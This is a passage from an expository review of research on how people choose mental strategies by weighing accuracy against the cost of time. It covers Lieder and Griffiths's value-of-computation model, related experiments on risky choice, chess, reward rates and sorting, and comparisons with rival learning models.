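Multiplying every VOC by k doesn't change their order, so the person should choose as if the payoffs were the same and the cost of time had been divided by k. If the payoffs in the example triple while γ stays at 0.1, the person should act as they would have at γ = 0.033 and use WADD, which has a VOC of 19.0, instead of LEX, which has a VOC of 18.1.

This only works if the stakes rise on one problem and stay the same on the rest. If they triple on every problem, the reward rate and γ triple too, and the best strategy doesn't change. With a 20-second delay, LEX would earn 0.744 points per second instead of 0.248, but it would still be the best strategy because the range of γ where it is best would now run from 0.16 to 0.90. A hungry rat in Niv and colleagues' model does speed up, because food becomes more valuable to it while hurrying takes the same energy.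 A person who hurries a decision loses reward instead, and that loss grows with the stakes.

Raising the stakes everywhere might still have a temporary effect, because the payoffs on the current problem go up at once while the person's estimate of γ takes time to catch up. Until it does, they should think more than usual. Otto and Daw showed participants the reward on offer before each judgment so that they could analyse its effect separately from that of the average reward.

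The benefit of thinking comes from the differences between payoffs, whatever their general level. Adding 20 points to every payoff on a single problem doesn't change which strategy is best, because all the VOCs rise by 20. If the 20 points were added on every problem, time would become more valuable but accuracy would matter no more than before. With the 20-second delay, guessing would then earn 1.19 points per second and LEX 1.05, so the person should switch from LEX to guessing. Boureau and colleagues summarise this in a rough formula, in which the net benefit of careful thought is the controllability of the environment minus its average reward. Controllability here means, roughly, how much better the best option is than a typical one.

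### What Lieder and Griffiths assumed

In their simulations, Lieder and Griffiths sometimes fixed γ in advance and sometimes gave the simulated person a starting value to revise:

| Task | Cost of time | Learned during the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting lists | 1 unit of reward per second | No |
| Risky choice (Payne and colleagues' experiment) | $7 an hour | No |
| Choosing investments (Rieskamp and Otto's experiment) | $7 an hour to start with | Yes |
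| Gambling for points (their own experiments) | 1 point per second to start with | Yes |
| Children's addition | A correct sum is worth 100 seconds | No |

Both sorting methods always produced a correctly sorted list, so the faster one had the higher VOC at any positive γ.

In risky choice, $7 an hour is a low price for time compared with payoffs of up to $9.99. On the first urn, where WADD's choice is worth 70 cents more than LEX's, LEX would be the better strategy only if WADD took over six minutes longer. The simulated people turned to heuristics under time pressure only because the slower strategies ran out of time. Versions of the model that did not use the VOC to choose strategies also adapted to the problems. The simulation therefore gives little support to $7 or any other specific cost of time.

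Where people learned γ during the task, the starting value mattered less. Rieskamp and Otto's participants made 168 decisions, and that experience would soon outweigh a prior belief given the weight of one minute's experience. In some of the gambles for points, a single choice could bring about 1,000 points. Someone who won that much in the first five seconds would raise their estimate of γ from 1 to about 16 points per second. Changing the assumption that each mental step takes one second would also have little effect. If steps took half a second, people would earn rewards twice as fast and γ would be about twice as high, so the reward given up by using each strategy would stay roughly the same.

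The cost of time matters more in the simulation of children's addition. A child who works out 4 + 3 by counting out each number and then the total takes 14 steps, or 7 seconds at half a second each. Counting on from the 4 takes 3 steps, or 1.5 seconds. At an exchange rate of 100 seconds per correct answer, the 5.5 seconds saved are worth 5.5% of a correct answer. When Lieder and Griffiths made the simulated children care only about accuracy, they never started counting on from the larger number, although real children do. So the model needs time to have some cost, but this doesn't show that 100 seconds is the right exchange rate.

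The $7 figure is close to the US federal minimum wage. *Spending time vs money* (2012) notes that researchers often use a person's hourly wage as the benchmark for the opportunity cost of their time. It also notes that people fail to work out this cost when nobody states it and underestimate it when prompted. If people do the same when deciding how long to think, they will act on a γ below their reward rate and deliberate for too long. Researchers have to infer the γ a person acts on from that person's choices.

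## Do people think less when time is costly and more when it is cheap?

Psychologists have tested the theory by changing how much time people have, or how much they can earn with it, and measuring how much they think. The first studies used deadlines because they are easy to impose.

### Choosing gambles against a deadline

In the experiment Payne and colleagues published in 1988, sixteen students each made 40 choices among four gambles. Each gamble paid up to $9.99, depending on which of four outcomes occurred, and at the end each student played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Boxes on a computer screen hid the probabilities and payoffs. A box opened when the student moved the cursor into it and closed when the cursor left, so the computer could record what the student looked at, in what order and for how long.

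The four probabilities were fairly even on half the problems and very uneven on the other half. Students had 15 seconds for half the problems of each kind and unlimited time for the rest. The problems came in random order, so anyone who wanted to adapt had to keep switching strategies without feedback.

| | No limit | 15 seconds | Even probabilities | Uneven probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent looking | 25.7 | 8.1 | 19.2 | 14.6 |
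| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Share of time on the most probable outcome | 37% | 40% | 34% | 44% |
| Search pattern | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.37 |

The search pattern score runs from +1, for studying one gamble at a time, to −1, for comparing all the gambles on one outcome at a time, as people using LEX or EBA do. When the probabilities were uneven, students clearly shifted towards the second kind of search. Uneven probabilities make LEX more accurate but don't make any strategy quicker, so the students must have been responding to accuracy as well as effort.

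The deadline mainly made students look at less information and look at it faster. Their search pattern also shifted towards comparing outcomes, but the shift narrowly missed statistical significance. The deadline reduced their accuracy in the first half of the session but hardly at all in the second. On problems with both a deadline and uneven probabilities, comparing outcomes was associated with better choices, as Payne and colleagues' simulations had predicted.

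When Payne and colleagues gave ten students 25 seconds instead of 15, the students sped up but showed no sign of changing strategy. Payne and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure first work faster, then look at less information, and switch strategies only if that isn't enough. The VOC model can't account for people working faster, because it assumes they can't change how long a strategy takes to execute.

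Lieder and Griffiths simulated the 15-second experiment 1,000 times. Each simulated person first practised on randomly generated problems to learn how well and how quickly each of ten strategies worked, then chose strategies by their VOC. The deadline raised the use of fast, selective strategies such as LEX and EBA by about 30%, and uneven probabilities raised it by about 44%.

Simulated people who used SCADS to choose strategies hardly changed, with shifts of a tenth of a percent or less. SCADS could have adapted in principle, because Lieder and Griffiths gave it categories such as "time pressure". But the strengths it had learned for problems in general outweighed those for particular types, and it settled on one strategy during practice. Lieder and Griffiths did not run SSL or RELACS, which can't distinguish between the problems.

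The VOC model predicted both directions correctly, but it probably overestimated the effect of the deadline. A person using WADD spends a quarter of their looking time on the most probable outcome, while one using LEX can spend nearly all of it there. If the students had switched to LEX as readily as the simulated people switched to selective strategies, the share of time spent on that outcome should have risen by much more than three percentage points. This comparison is rough because someone using EBA may look at several outcomes.

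A deadline is also a poor test of whether people take the value of time into account, because WADD takes about a minute on these problems and nobody could finish it in 15 seconds, however much they valued their time. In *When time is money*, John Payne and colleagues made delay itself costly instead. People generally adapted in two experiments. But when delay was costly, they had lower expected payoffs when aiming for accuracy than when aiming to save effort, presumably because the extra thought cost more than it gained.

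### When thinking doesn't pay

In their second experiment, Lieder and Griffiths put 100 people in an environment where thinking was nearly always a waste of time. The participants had three four-minute blocks in which to win as many points as they could, with feedback only in the middle block. On each problem they could study the gambles, pick one without looking, or skip to the next problem. The screen always stated the range of possible payoffs, and the four types of problem were equally common:

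| Type | Payoffs (points) | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| All great | 990 to 1,010 | Pick at random |
| All bad | −1,010 to −1,000 | Skip |
| High stakes | −1,000 to 1,000 | Skip |
| Low stakes | −10 to 10 | Skip |

Skipping a problem that could earn 1,000 points can make sense. Suppose a person spends two seconds on each problem and skips everything except the all-great ones. Four problems take eight seconds and earn about 1,000 points, or about 125 points per second. Studying a high-stakes problem for ten seconds would therefore mean giving up about 1,250 points, which is more than the problem could earn.

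Participants learned to think less. They looked at one or more payoffs on 37% of problems in the first block and 19% in the last. Their points per second rose by about one standard deviation, while their points per decision barely changed, so they gained by deciding faster. They also became more likely to pick at random when all the payoffs were great, and less likely to do so on the other problems.

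Participants didn't behave quite as the model predicted. They earned a higher reward rate in the first block than the simulated people did, and they reduced their thinking less afterwards. One possible reason is that the simulated people began with an estimate of 1 point per second, while a real person who saw "990 to 1,010" on the screen could tell immediately that time was valuable. Participants also looked at an average of about three payoffs on high-stakes problems, more than on any other type, even though they should have skipped these problems.

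A more basic worry is that the participants may have got bored. They looked at less information on all four types of problem as the session went on (though the drop on low-stakes problems wasn't statistically significant), as bored people would. Their selective use of random choice counts against this explanation, but Lieder and Griffiths wanted a case where boredom would cause the opposite change to the one the theory predicts.

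### When thinking starts to pay

In their third experiment, Lieder and Griffiths first made small gambles a waste of time, then made them the only way to win points. They recruited 201 people and excluded 57 who could not recall the payoffs well enough at the end, leaving 144. Nobody could skip a problem. In the first two blocks, people could win or lose up to 100 points on half the problems and up to 10 on the other, low-stakes half. The last three blocks had no large gambles. Each began with four low-stakes problems. After those, people lost 90 to 100 points on three-quarters of the problems whatever they chose, and the rest were low-stakes.

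A bored person should look at less and less as such a session goes on, whereas the theory predicts that people will look at more on the low-stakes problems. Between the third block and the fifth, participants changed as follows:

| | Third block | Fifth block |
|---|---|---|
| Items looked at per low-stakes problem | 4.97 | 6.42 |
| Low-stakes problems studied at all | 49% | 59% |
| Points won per low-stakes problem | 1.93 | 2.42 |
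| Items looked at per losing problem | 2.95 | 2.51 |

Boredom can't explain why participants in the third experiment put more thought into low-stakes problems. They weren't just becoming more diligent either, because they looked at less information on the losing problems, where thinking could gain them almost nothing. Some participants in the second experiment may have been bored, but the third experiment makes it unlikely that boredom explains all of the learning.

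Lieder and Griffiths also report that the average reward rate improved from −2.00 to −1.16 points per second, which they credit to better decisions. I find this less convincing, because people who are losing points on average can lose fewer per second simply by taking longer. Participants slowed from 12.9 to 8.3 decisions a minute, which by itself would have brought the rate to about −1.3. The extra points per low-stakes problem are better evidence that thinking helped.

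The changes were also small. The number of items people looked at rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, and on the low-stakes problems that they did study, it rose only from 10.1 to 10.9. Participants moved in the right direction but still thought too little by the model's standard, since the simulated people studied 20–30% more problems than the real ones.

In the second experiment, by contrast, the share of problems studied fell by about 0.8 standard deviations. The third experiment had shorter blocks, and participants had to remember which payoffs went with which game instead of reading them off the screen, so the difference in results doesn't necessarily mean that it is easier for people to learn to think less than to learn to think more.

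Lieder and Griffiths compared their model with 14 others, including versions of SSL, RELACS and SCADS and versions of their own model with a component removed. Only the full model reproduced the main changes in both experiments. The comparison tested only whether each model predicted the direction of the changes, and the full model got their size wrong.

### Chess players and their clocks

People in these experiments had only minutes to learn what their time was worth, whereas regular chess players have had much more practice. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed about 12.5 million games on the website Lichess. Each player has a clock that runs while they think, and they lose if it runs out.

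Russek and colleagues used Stockfish, a chess program that plays above grandmaster level, to estimate how much a player could gain by thinking. The move it ranked highest after the shallowest possible search stood in for the player's first impression. They then ran a much deeper search, to a depth of 15, and treated its evaluations as correct. They defined the benefit of thinking as the player's chance of winning after the best move minus their chance after the first-impression move.

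In one position, the shallow search favoured taking a pawn with the queen. The deep search found that this would let the opponent force checkmate, and that a different queen move would prevent it. If the first move left a 20% chance of winning and the second a 60% chance, the benefit of searching deeper would be 0.4. When both searches favour the same move, the benefit is zero.

In all eleven time formats that Russek and colleagues examined, players thought longer when the benefit of thinking was larger. Raising that benefit from 0 to 0.4 added about 0.67 seconds to the average move in games with one minute per player, and about 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. Both increases are roughly 1% of the starting clock, so players with ten times as much time added about ten times as much thinking for the same increase in benefit.

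Stronger players matched their thinking time more closely to its benefit, although the difference was modest. Russek and colleagues found the same result when they replaced Stockfish's initial choice of move in each position with a move from a program trained to imitate weaker players. This suggests that the difference did not arise only because Stockfish's initial choices resemble those of strong players.

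Players can't know how much thinking will help before they have done it. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected benefit, by treating the true value of each promising move as uncertain and averaging over the possibilities. This explained thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Players took longer over positions where the expected benefit was high, even when the deep search confirmed the first move. However, the researchers used the deep search to decide how uncertain each move's value was, so they haven't explained how a player could estimate this.

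Russek and colleagues also measured the cost of time instead of assuming it. Chess players want to win the game, not to earn as many points per minute as possible, so the reward rate is the wrong measure of what a second is worth. The researchers compared how often players won from equally good positions with different amounts of time left. Using up the clock lowered the chance of winning at an increasing rate, and the loss depended on how much time remained. The constant γ in the VOC formula would therefore be wrong for chess.

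Given these costs, a player should think longer when more time remains. They should also think longer when the benefit is greater, but less than proportionally. Players' average times followed both patterns across the formats. Within a game, they responded less to the time remaining than they should have, and they moved most slowly in the middle. Russek and colleagues suggest that players often decide on their opening moves in advance and may rely on a habitual pace for each format instead of adjusting to the clock.

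Nobody assigned players to easy or hard positions, so difficulty could account for some of these results. In many tasks, people take longer when there are more options or the options are harder to tell apart, whether or not the extra time is worth it. Difficulty could therefore explain why players think longer when thinking has a greater benefit, but it wouldn't explain why they think longer for the same benefit when they have more time on the clock.

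### Varying the reward rate

Other experiments have varied what people earn per second while keeping the task the same. Otto and Daw let the reward for a correct answer drift between about 1 and 100 cents while participants answered as many questions as they could in 15 or 20 minutes. In one task, participants compared numbers of dots. In another, the Simon task, they pressed a left or right button according to a circle's colour while ignoring which side of the screen it was on. In the third, they switched between judging a box's colour and judging its pattern.

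In all three tasks, people answered faster and made more mistakes when they had recently been earning more, as they should if the reward rate determines how much time is worth. But the answers took less than a second, so these experiments measure how much care people take rather than which strategy they choose.

The results of the switching task are harder to explain as a rational trade-off. Slower answers were no more accurate than faster ones, so people did not have to give up accuracy to answer faster. Yet they still became less accurate when the reward rate rose. Otto and Daw tentatively conclude that high rewards make people reduce their effort by reflex, and they contrast this with Lieder and Griffiths's view that people learn which ways of thinking are worth the time and effort. Such a reflex might be useful in most situations, even though it was not in this task.

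The reward for the current question made no difference in any of the three tasks, although the VOC formula implies that people should take more care when a question pays more than usual. In *The Cost of Regulating Effort* (Kukkonen, Braem and colleagues, 2025), participants saw cues about the coming reward or difficulty, but used them only when a cue applied to several trials in a row. A possible explanation for both results is that changing one's level of effort itself takes time or effort, so it may not be worth doing for a single question.

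*Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* used a self-paced task and varied the reward for correct answers separately from the penalty for errors. Higher rewards made people faster without making them less accurate, and higher penalties made them slower and more accurate. People maximising their reward rate would respond in both these ways.

Later studies by Devine, Neumann and colleagues, in *Seizing the opportunity*, and by Lin, Ristic and colleagues (2022) also linked high reward rates to faster, more error-prone answers. The most careful replication so far, *Dissecting the contribution of recent reward versus recent performance history*, gave a mixed result. Spronkers, Koolschijn and colleagues (2026), including Otto and Daw, registered their plan in advance and repeated the Simon task in a laboratory with 68 people. Participants were again less accurate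 when the reward rate was high, but they were no faster. The reward on offer again had no effect.

Spronkers and colleagues then found that people's recent accuracy predicted their performance better than their recent reward rate did. Only correct answers earned anything, so people who had been accurate lately had also earned more. Their apparent response to the value of time may therefore have been a response to how well they had been doing. This analysis wasn't part of the original plan, so it needs to be replicated.

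In *On-task errors drive effort avoidance more than opportunity costs*, Embrey, Mason and colleagues (2025) changed the value of what people could be doing instead. In their first experiment, raising the pay for an alternative task affected neither how people felt about the main task nor how well they did it. In two more experiments, a more enjoyable alternative may have made the main task feel more boring or effortful, but people's speed and accuracy did not change correspondingly. Embrey and colleagues suggest that people may avoid demanding tasks because they dislike making errors.

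These null results count most against the idea that mental effort feels unpleasant because it signals a missed opportunity. They are weaker evidence against Lieder and Griffiths's account of strategy choice, because participants in their second experiment could earn more by moving on to the next problem and learned to do so. But the null results suggest that people may respond to the value of their time only when they can see how it affects their earnings in the current task.

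## How could a mind learn which strategy suits which problem?

To follow the VOC rule, a person has to know how good each strategy's answer will be and how long it will take before using any of them. Trying them all to find out would use up the time the rule is meant to save. In the example with three strategies, running all three takes 26 seconds, which takes 2.6 points off the score at 0.1 points per second. The person would end up with WADD's answer, worth 7.0 points, for a net score of 4.4, which is lower than the 4.9 from guessing straight away.

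### The regress objection

The person could reason about the strategies instead of running them, but this reasoning takes time too. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) state this objection formally in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. Suppose a person stops trying to maximise utility, U, and tries to maximise U − C, where C is the utility lost in working out what to do. If we write U′ for U − C, the person is maximising U′, which is another ordinary maximisation problem and typically a harder one than the original. Solving it loses further utility, C′, which U′ leaves out. Subtracting C′ creates a third problem with its own loss, and so on without end.

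Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, describes the same sequence for someone deciding how much to save for retirement. Before settling on an amount, they could decide how to work it out, and before that, how to choose a way of working it out. Lieder and Griffiths's theory is about this last choice, but a person could also deliberate about how to make it. In daily life, people do stop somewhere. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, takes the problem to be explaining why it is rational to stop there.

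Some theorists have tried to prove that the sequence settles down, either because the problems converge on a limit or because deliberating at any higher level would lead to the same action. Thorstad doubts that these proofs help much. Each further level is harder to solve and soon adds very little, so the problems in the proofs become less and less like the ones people face.

People who use simple heuristics instead of maximising also face the regress, because they still have to choose which heuristic to use. Gigerenzer and colleagues had argued for simple heuristics on the grounds that a person who optimises under constraints must keep deciding how much information to consider. Feeney (2001), in *Simple heuristics*, replied that their heuristics can also lead to an endless series of decisions about how best to decide.

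### Learning the value instead of calculating it

Lieder and Griffiths reply that people learn from experience to predict the VOC from a problem's features, rather than working it out afresh each time. They also argued in 2015 that choosing a strategy takes the same time however large the problem is, whereas carrying out a strategy like WADD takes longer as the problem grows. Choosing well is therefore most worthwhile on large problems, where careful calculation takes too long and the wrong heuristic can lead to a bad decision.

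They suggest that a small network of neurons could make the predictions. Signals take milliseconds to pass from one layer of neurons to the next, and a circuit can pick out the largest of several values in less than a tenth of a second. A person may also have few strategies to compare. Julian Marewski and Lael Schooler pointed out in 2011 that most situations rule out many strategies, for example because the person can't recall the information those strategies require.

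This answers the practical objection only if the brain makes the predictions automatically, without anything like conscious arithmetic. With three strategies and three features, a person consciously predicting every strategy's reward and time would have to do 18 multiplications. At the 2.2 seconds per multiplication that Bettman and colleagues estimated, this would take about 40 seconds, twice as long as WADD. Automatic prediction is plausible, but Lieder and Griffiths's experiments measured what people chose, not how long they took to choose it.

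Lieder and Griffiths define the best way to learn which strategy to use as the one that gives a person the highest total value of computation (VOC) over all the problems they will meet. Finding it would be even harder than choosing the best strategy for each problem. Lieder and Griffiths don't assume that anyone finds it, but propose a particular way of learning that should work well.

Ortega and colleagues concede that people can still use metareasoning. Their argument shows only that metareasoning can't be the complete formal solution to the problem of limited resources. They instead suppose that a person tries to maximise utility alone and gets interrupted at a moment they can't foresee. To an observer, the person seems to have weighed utility against the resources used in thinking, although they never considered those resources. This explains how someone could stop at a reasonable point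 without a regress. It explains less well why a person starts with LEX on one problem and WADD on the next.

### From features to predictions

Computer scientists call this kind of learning problem a contextual bandit, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A gambler chooses among several machines whose payouts depend on visible signs, and each pull reveals only that machine's payout. Similarly, a person who uses LEX learns how well LEX did but not how well WADD would have done.

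Since hardly any problem comes up twice, the person can't just remember which strategy worked on it last time. In Lieder and Griffiths's model, they learn how each visible feature of a problem affects each strategy. They make two predictions for every strategy s, each a weighted sum of the features f<sub>1</sub>, f<sub>2</sub> and so on:

predicted reward = Σ w<sup>R</sup><sub>k,s</sub> · f<sub>k</sub>

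predicted time = Σ w<sup>T</sup><sub>k,s</sub> · f<sub>k</sub>

The weight w<sup>R</sup><sub>k,s</sub> is the amount by which the reward from strategy s goes up when feature k goes up by one, and w<sup>T</sup><sub>k,s</sub> is the same for time. The person then combines the predictions with their estimate of γ:

predicted VOC = predicted reward − γ · predicted time

For example, suppose a person predicts how well each strategy will do on a new problem from a single feature, p, the probability of the most likely outcome. On past problems where p was 0.3, LEX earned 6.0 points and WADD 8.0. Where p was 0.7, LEX earned 6.2 and WADD 7.0. Straight lines through these points give a predicted reward of 5.85 + 0.5p for LEX and 8.75 − 2.5p for WADD. LEX always takes 5 seconds and WADD 20.

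The person now meets a new problem where p is 0.5. At γ = 0.1, LEX has a predicted VOC of 5.6 and WADD 5.5, so they should use LEX. If p is 0.4, the predictions are 5.55 for LEX and 5.75 for WADD, so they should use WADD. The switching point is p = 0.47.

Learning reward and time separately helps when the cost of time changes. If γ falls to 0.02, the switching point moves to p = 0.87, and a person who knows both predictions can adjust at once. Someone who had learned only the combined score for each strategy would need new experience before adjusting.

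John Anderson had already proposed in 1990 that people favour strategies with a high value of P · G − C, where G is the value of reaching the goal, P is the strategy's estimated chance of success and C is its estimated cost. People learn both estimates from experience. Lieder and Griffiths added the use of features, which lets experience with one problem inform the choice of strategy on similar ones.

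### Updating the weights

A beginner doesn't know the weights. The model represents their belief about each weight as a bell curve, which is wide when they are unsure and narrow when they are confident. In most of the simulations, the curves start centred on zero. Each time the person uses a strategy, they observe the reward and the time it took, and revise that strategy's curves by Bayes' rule. This method, called Bayesian linear regression, uses the same kind of averaging as the estimate of γ.

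A straight line doesn't work when the only feedback is "right" or "wrong", because it could predict a 120% chance of being right. For these tasks the model passes the weighted sum through the logistic function:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−sum</sup>)

A sum of 0 gives a 50% chance of being right, a sum of 2 gives 88%, and a sum of 4 gives 98%. The prediction stays below 100% however large the sum is.

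The person also has to find out which features matter. In the model, they compare every subset of the features and keep the one that is most probable given their experience. For the sorting task, Lieder and Griffiths started from two features, the length of the list and a measure of how far out of order it was, and multiplied them and their logarithms together in various ways to get 15 terms. These terms have more than 30,000 subsets. A statistical shortcut makes the comparison manageable for a computer, but people seem unlikely to do anything similar. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that a brain might instead learn useful features gradually, by correcting its prediction errors.

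### Trying strategies that look worse

A person who always used the strategy with the highest predicted VOC might abandon one that did badly the first time, perhaps by bad luck, and never find out that it is usually the best. But repeatedly trying poor strategies is wasteful too.

Lieder and Griffiths resolve this with Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The person draws a random value for each weight from its bell curve, where likelier values come up more often, rather than using their best estimate. The person then calculates each strategy's VOC from these values and uses the strategy with the highest VOC. They draw new values for the next problem.

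Suppose a person estimates that LEX is worth 5.7 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that a strategy they have barely tried is worth 5.0, with a standard deviation of 1. The unfamiliar strategy will come out ahead in about 24% of draws, so they will try it about that often. If it really is worth 5.0, its curve will narrow around that value as they gain experience. Once its standard deviation has shrunk to 0.2, it will come out ahead less than once in a thousand draws. If it is really worth more than 5.7, the person will come to prefer it.

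A person using Thompson sampling chooses each strategy with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one, given what they know. This would explain why the same person uses different strategies on very similar problems. Other ways of exploring, such as occasionally picking a strategy at random, would also produce variable choices. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that their results show only that people explore in some way.

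### Choosing between two ways of sorting

Researchers can't easily see which mental strategy a person uses, so Lieder and Griffiths first tested the model on cocktail sort and merge sort, the two sorting methods whose steps they had timed. Cocktail sort is quick when a list is short or already nearly in order, but very slow on a long list in reverse order. By their timing formulas, a completely reversed list of 64 numbers would take roughly 17 minutes with a standard version of cocktail sort and 7 minutes with merge sort. If only one number were out of place, cocktail sort would take about a minute, while merge sort would still take about 7.

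In this experiment, 100 people practised both methods on eleven lists. They then chose a method for each of 18 new lists, knowing they would have to carry out one of their choices. The long lists contained 49 to 64 numbers, although nobody had practised on lists of more than 32. *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection* (Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues, 2014) had reported the experiment in an early form.

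| New lists | Faster method | How often people chose merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Long, nearly reversed | Merge sort | 82% |
| Long, nearly sorted | Cocktail sort | 30% |
| Short, nearly sorted | Cocktail sort | 27% |

83% of participants chose merge sort more often when it was better than when it was worse. The same was true of 70.5% of the simulated people in Lieder and Griffiths's model.

SSL and RELACS could not reproduce this pattern. Cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so simulated people who learned only which method was faster on average kept using it for the long reversed lists. SCADS also failed when it had separate categories for length and order. When Lieder and Griffiths gave it categories such as "long and inverted" and penalized the time taken, it did better, and 59% of simulated people chose adaptively. A model's performance therefore depends heavily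 on how it represents the problems, as well as on how it learns.

The result is strong evidence that people take a problem's features into account, but weaker evidence that they learn in the way the model describes. Participants carried out every step of both methods, and someone who has moved a number through a reversed list one swap at a time can work out that a longer list would be very slow to sort this way. The simulated people learned only from times and results, which may be why the real people did better.

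### Which parts of the model are needed

Lieder and Griffiths removed one part of the model at a time and checked whether what was left could still match people's behaviour. In the table, "yes" means that the model failed without that part:

| Task | Features | Choosing by VOC | Separate predictions of reward and time | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting lists | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Risky choice under a deadline | Yes | No | No | Yes |
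| Learning to think less | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning to think more | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Children's addition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each of the model's four parts was needed in at least one case, but only children's addition needed all four. In the experiment where people learned to think less, the model didn't need features, because the screen stated the range of payoffs on each problem and that was enough to choose well.

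The case for separate predictions is the weakest. They made no difference in three of the five tasks, and Lieder and Griffiths grant that the advantage of separate predictions in the other two may come from incidental assumptions. They suggest that a better test would let people settle on a good balance between speed and accuracy, then make only one of the two less valuable. People who had learned separate predictions should then change strategy at once, as in the example where γ fell to 0.02.

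### Switching from one problem to the next

If people learn only which strategy works best on average, they should do badly when the best strategy keeps changing. Lieder and Griffiths simulated environments in which 0% to 100% of the problems were compensatory. They designed the problems so that WADD was always right on compensatory problems and always wrong on noncompensatory ones, and TTB did the reverse. As the mixture approached half and half, simulated people who used SSL, RELACS or SCADS fell to 50% correct, no better than chance. Those who used each problem's features to choose a strategy stayed above 60%.

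An early test of this prediction gave an ambiguous result. Lieder and Griffiths had 120 people play a banker deciding 30 times which of two companies should get a loan. Participants chose the right company 64.6% of the time, well above chance, but they did not improve significantly. The session took about five minutes, and even the right choice brought good feedback only about three-quarters of the time, so there was little opportunity to learn.

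In their fourth experiment, Lieder and Griffiths had 100 people make 100 decisions each and gave them much more reliable feedback. Participants saw how the companies scored on three to six attributes and how valid each attribute was. Six of the twelve possible attributes were reliable, with validities from 83% to 95%, and the other six were unreliable, with validities from 51% to 63%. Noncompensatory problems had exactly one reliable attribute, while the attributes in compensatory problems were either all reliable or all unreliable. Participants got good feedback 95% of the time when their choice matched the right strategy and 5% of the time when it didn't.

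People's choices agreed with the right strategy on 76.2% of decisions, rising from 70.4% in the first ten to 80.4% in the last ten. All of the improvement came from the noncompensatory problems, where they had started worse. They again did better than every model, including Lieder and Griffiths's own. They were right 73% of the time on the first decision, before any feedback, so they must have had much of this ability before the experiment.

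Lieder and Griffiths warn that participants may have used one strategy that works on both kinds of problem. One candidate is to weight each attribute by the logarithm of its odds of being right, ln(v / (1 − v)), where v is its validity. Bayes' rule gives these weights if the attributes are independent of one another. An attribute with a validity of 60% then gets a weight of 0.41, and one with a validity of 90% gets 2.20. WADD, as Lieder and Griffiths define it, adds up the validities themselves, so the 60% attribute counts for two-thirds as much as the 90% one. This gives far too much weight to attributes that are hardly better than a coin toss.

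Someone who uses these weights would be right on every noncompensatory problem in the experiment. In the hardest one, the single reliable attribute has a validity of 83% and favours company A, while the five best unreliable attributes all favour company B. The reliable attribute has a weight of 1.59 and the other five add up to 1.54, so the person chooses A, as TTB does, whereas WADD chooses B by 2.88 to 0.83. The person would also usually agree with WADD when all the attributes were reliable, but would make many mistakes when all of them were unreliable. They would score far above 50% without ever switching strategies.

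This possibility could also explain the learning, because people who gradually gave less weight to unreliable attributes would improve on noncompensatory problems, where participants did improve. The experiment rules out the idea that people pick either TTB or WADD by its average success, but it can't show that they switch between the two. The sorting experiment is better evidence for switching because participants had to name the method they would use.

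### Where a simpler model fits better

In Rieskamp and Otto's 2006 experiment, one group made all their investment decisions in a compensatory environment and another group made all theirs in a noncompensatory one, so nobody needed to switch between strategies. Over seven blocks, each group's choices moved towards the strategy that suited its environment.

In 2015, Lieder and Griffiths found that their model and SSL fitted these data about equally well. When they fitted both models again in 2017, SSL did clearly better, with an average squared error of 0.0018 compared with 0.0043 for their own model. They also compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that is lower for models that fit better and have fewer adjustable parameters. SSL scored 60.7, the three versions of SCADS between 61.1 and 62.4, and Lieder and Griffiths's model 68.9. SSL and Lieder and Griffiths's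 model each had two adjustable parameters, so the gap between their scores comes entirely from the fit. With both models at their best-fitting settings, the data were about 60 times as probable under SSL as under Lieder and Griffiths's model.

Lieder and Griffiths advise against drawing strong conclusions from this. Both models assumed that people use only TTB and WADD, but real people probably have many more strategies. They argue that if the simulations included more strategies, simulated people would learn more gradually and Lieder and Griffiths' model would probably fit better.

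This explanation is not convincing as it stands. SSL was limited to the same two strategies and still fitted better, so the small number of strategies explains the worse fit of Lieder and Griffiths's model only if adding more would help their model more than it would help SSL. They did not report a simulation showing this. It is also unclear whether their model had to learn too quickly, since one of its two adjustable numbers sets how much experience it takes to change a person's mind.

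The features don't seem to be the problem either, because the fit got slightly worse (a BIC of 70.5) when Lieder and Griffiths removed them. Penalizing strategies for the time they take is also unlikely to be the problem, because it hardly changed the fit of SCADS. The remaining explanation is the way the model turns experience into choices. In SSL, past payoffs accumulate, so a person shifts gradually to a better strategy. This may better describe how groups of people change their habits.

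Rieskamp used SSL to explain why participants in an experiment by Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer were slow to adapt when the environment changed. Under SSL, someone who has earned 1,000 points with WADD and 100 with TTB needs to earn another 900 with TTB before they are equally likely to use either, even if WADD has stopped working altogether.

The size of SSL's advantage depends on whether the two groups are fitted separately or with the same settings. When Lieder and Griffiths analysed them separately, SSL led by less than 2 BIC points in each group, which is weak evidence. Its lead was larger when both groups were fitted with the same settings. The models were also fitted to only 14 numbers, the average use of TTB by each group in each block. Such averages can rise smoothly even if every person in the group switches suddenly.

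So when one strategy is best throughout, a person can do well by learning from average success, and SSL describes the result at least as well as a more elaborate theory. But SSL can't explain the sorting experiment, where the method with the best average success was the wrong one for the long reversed lists.

### Learning to add

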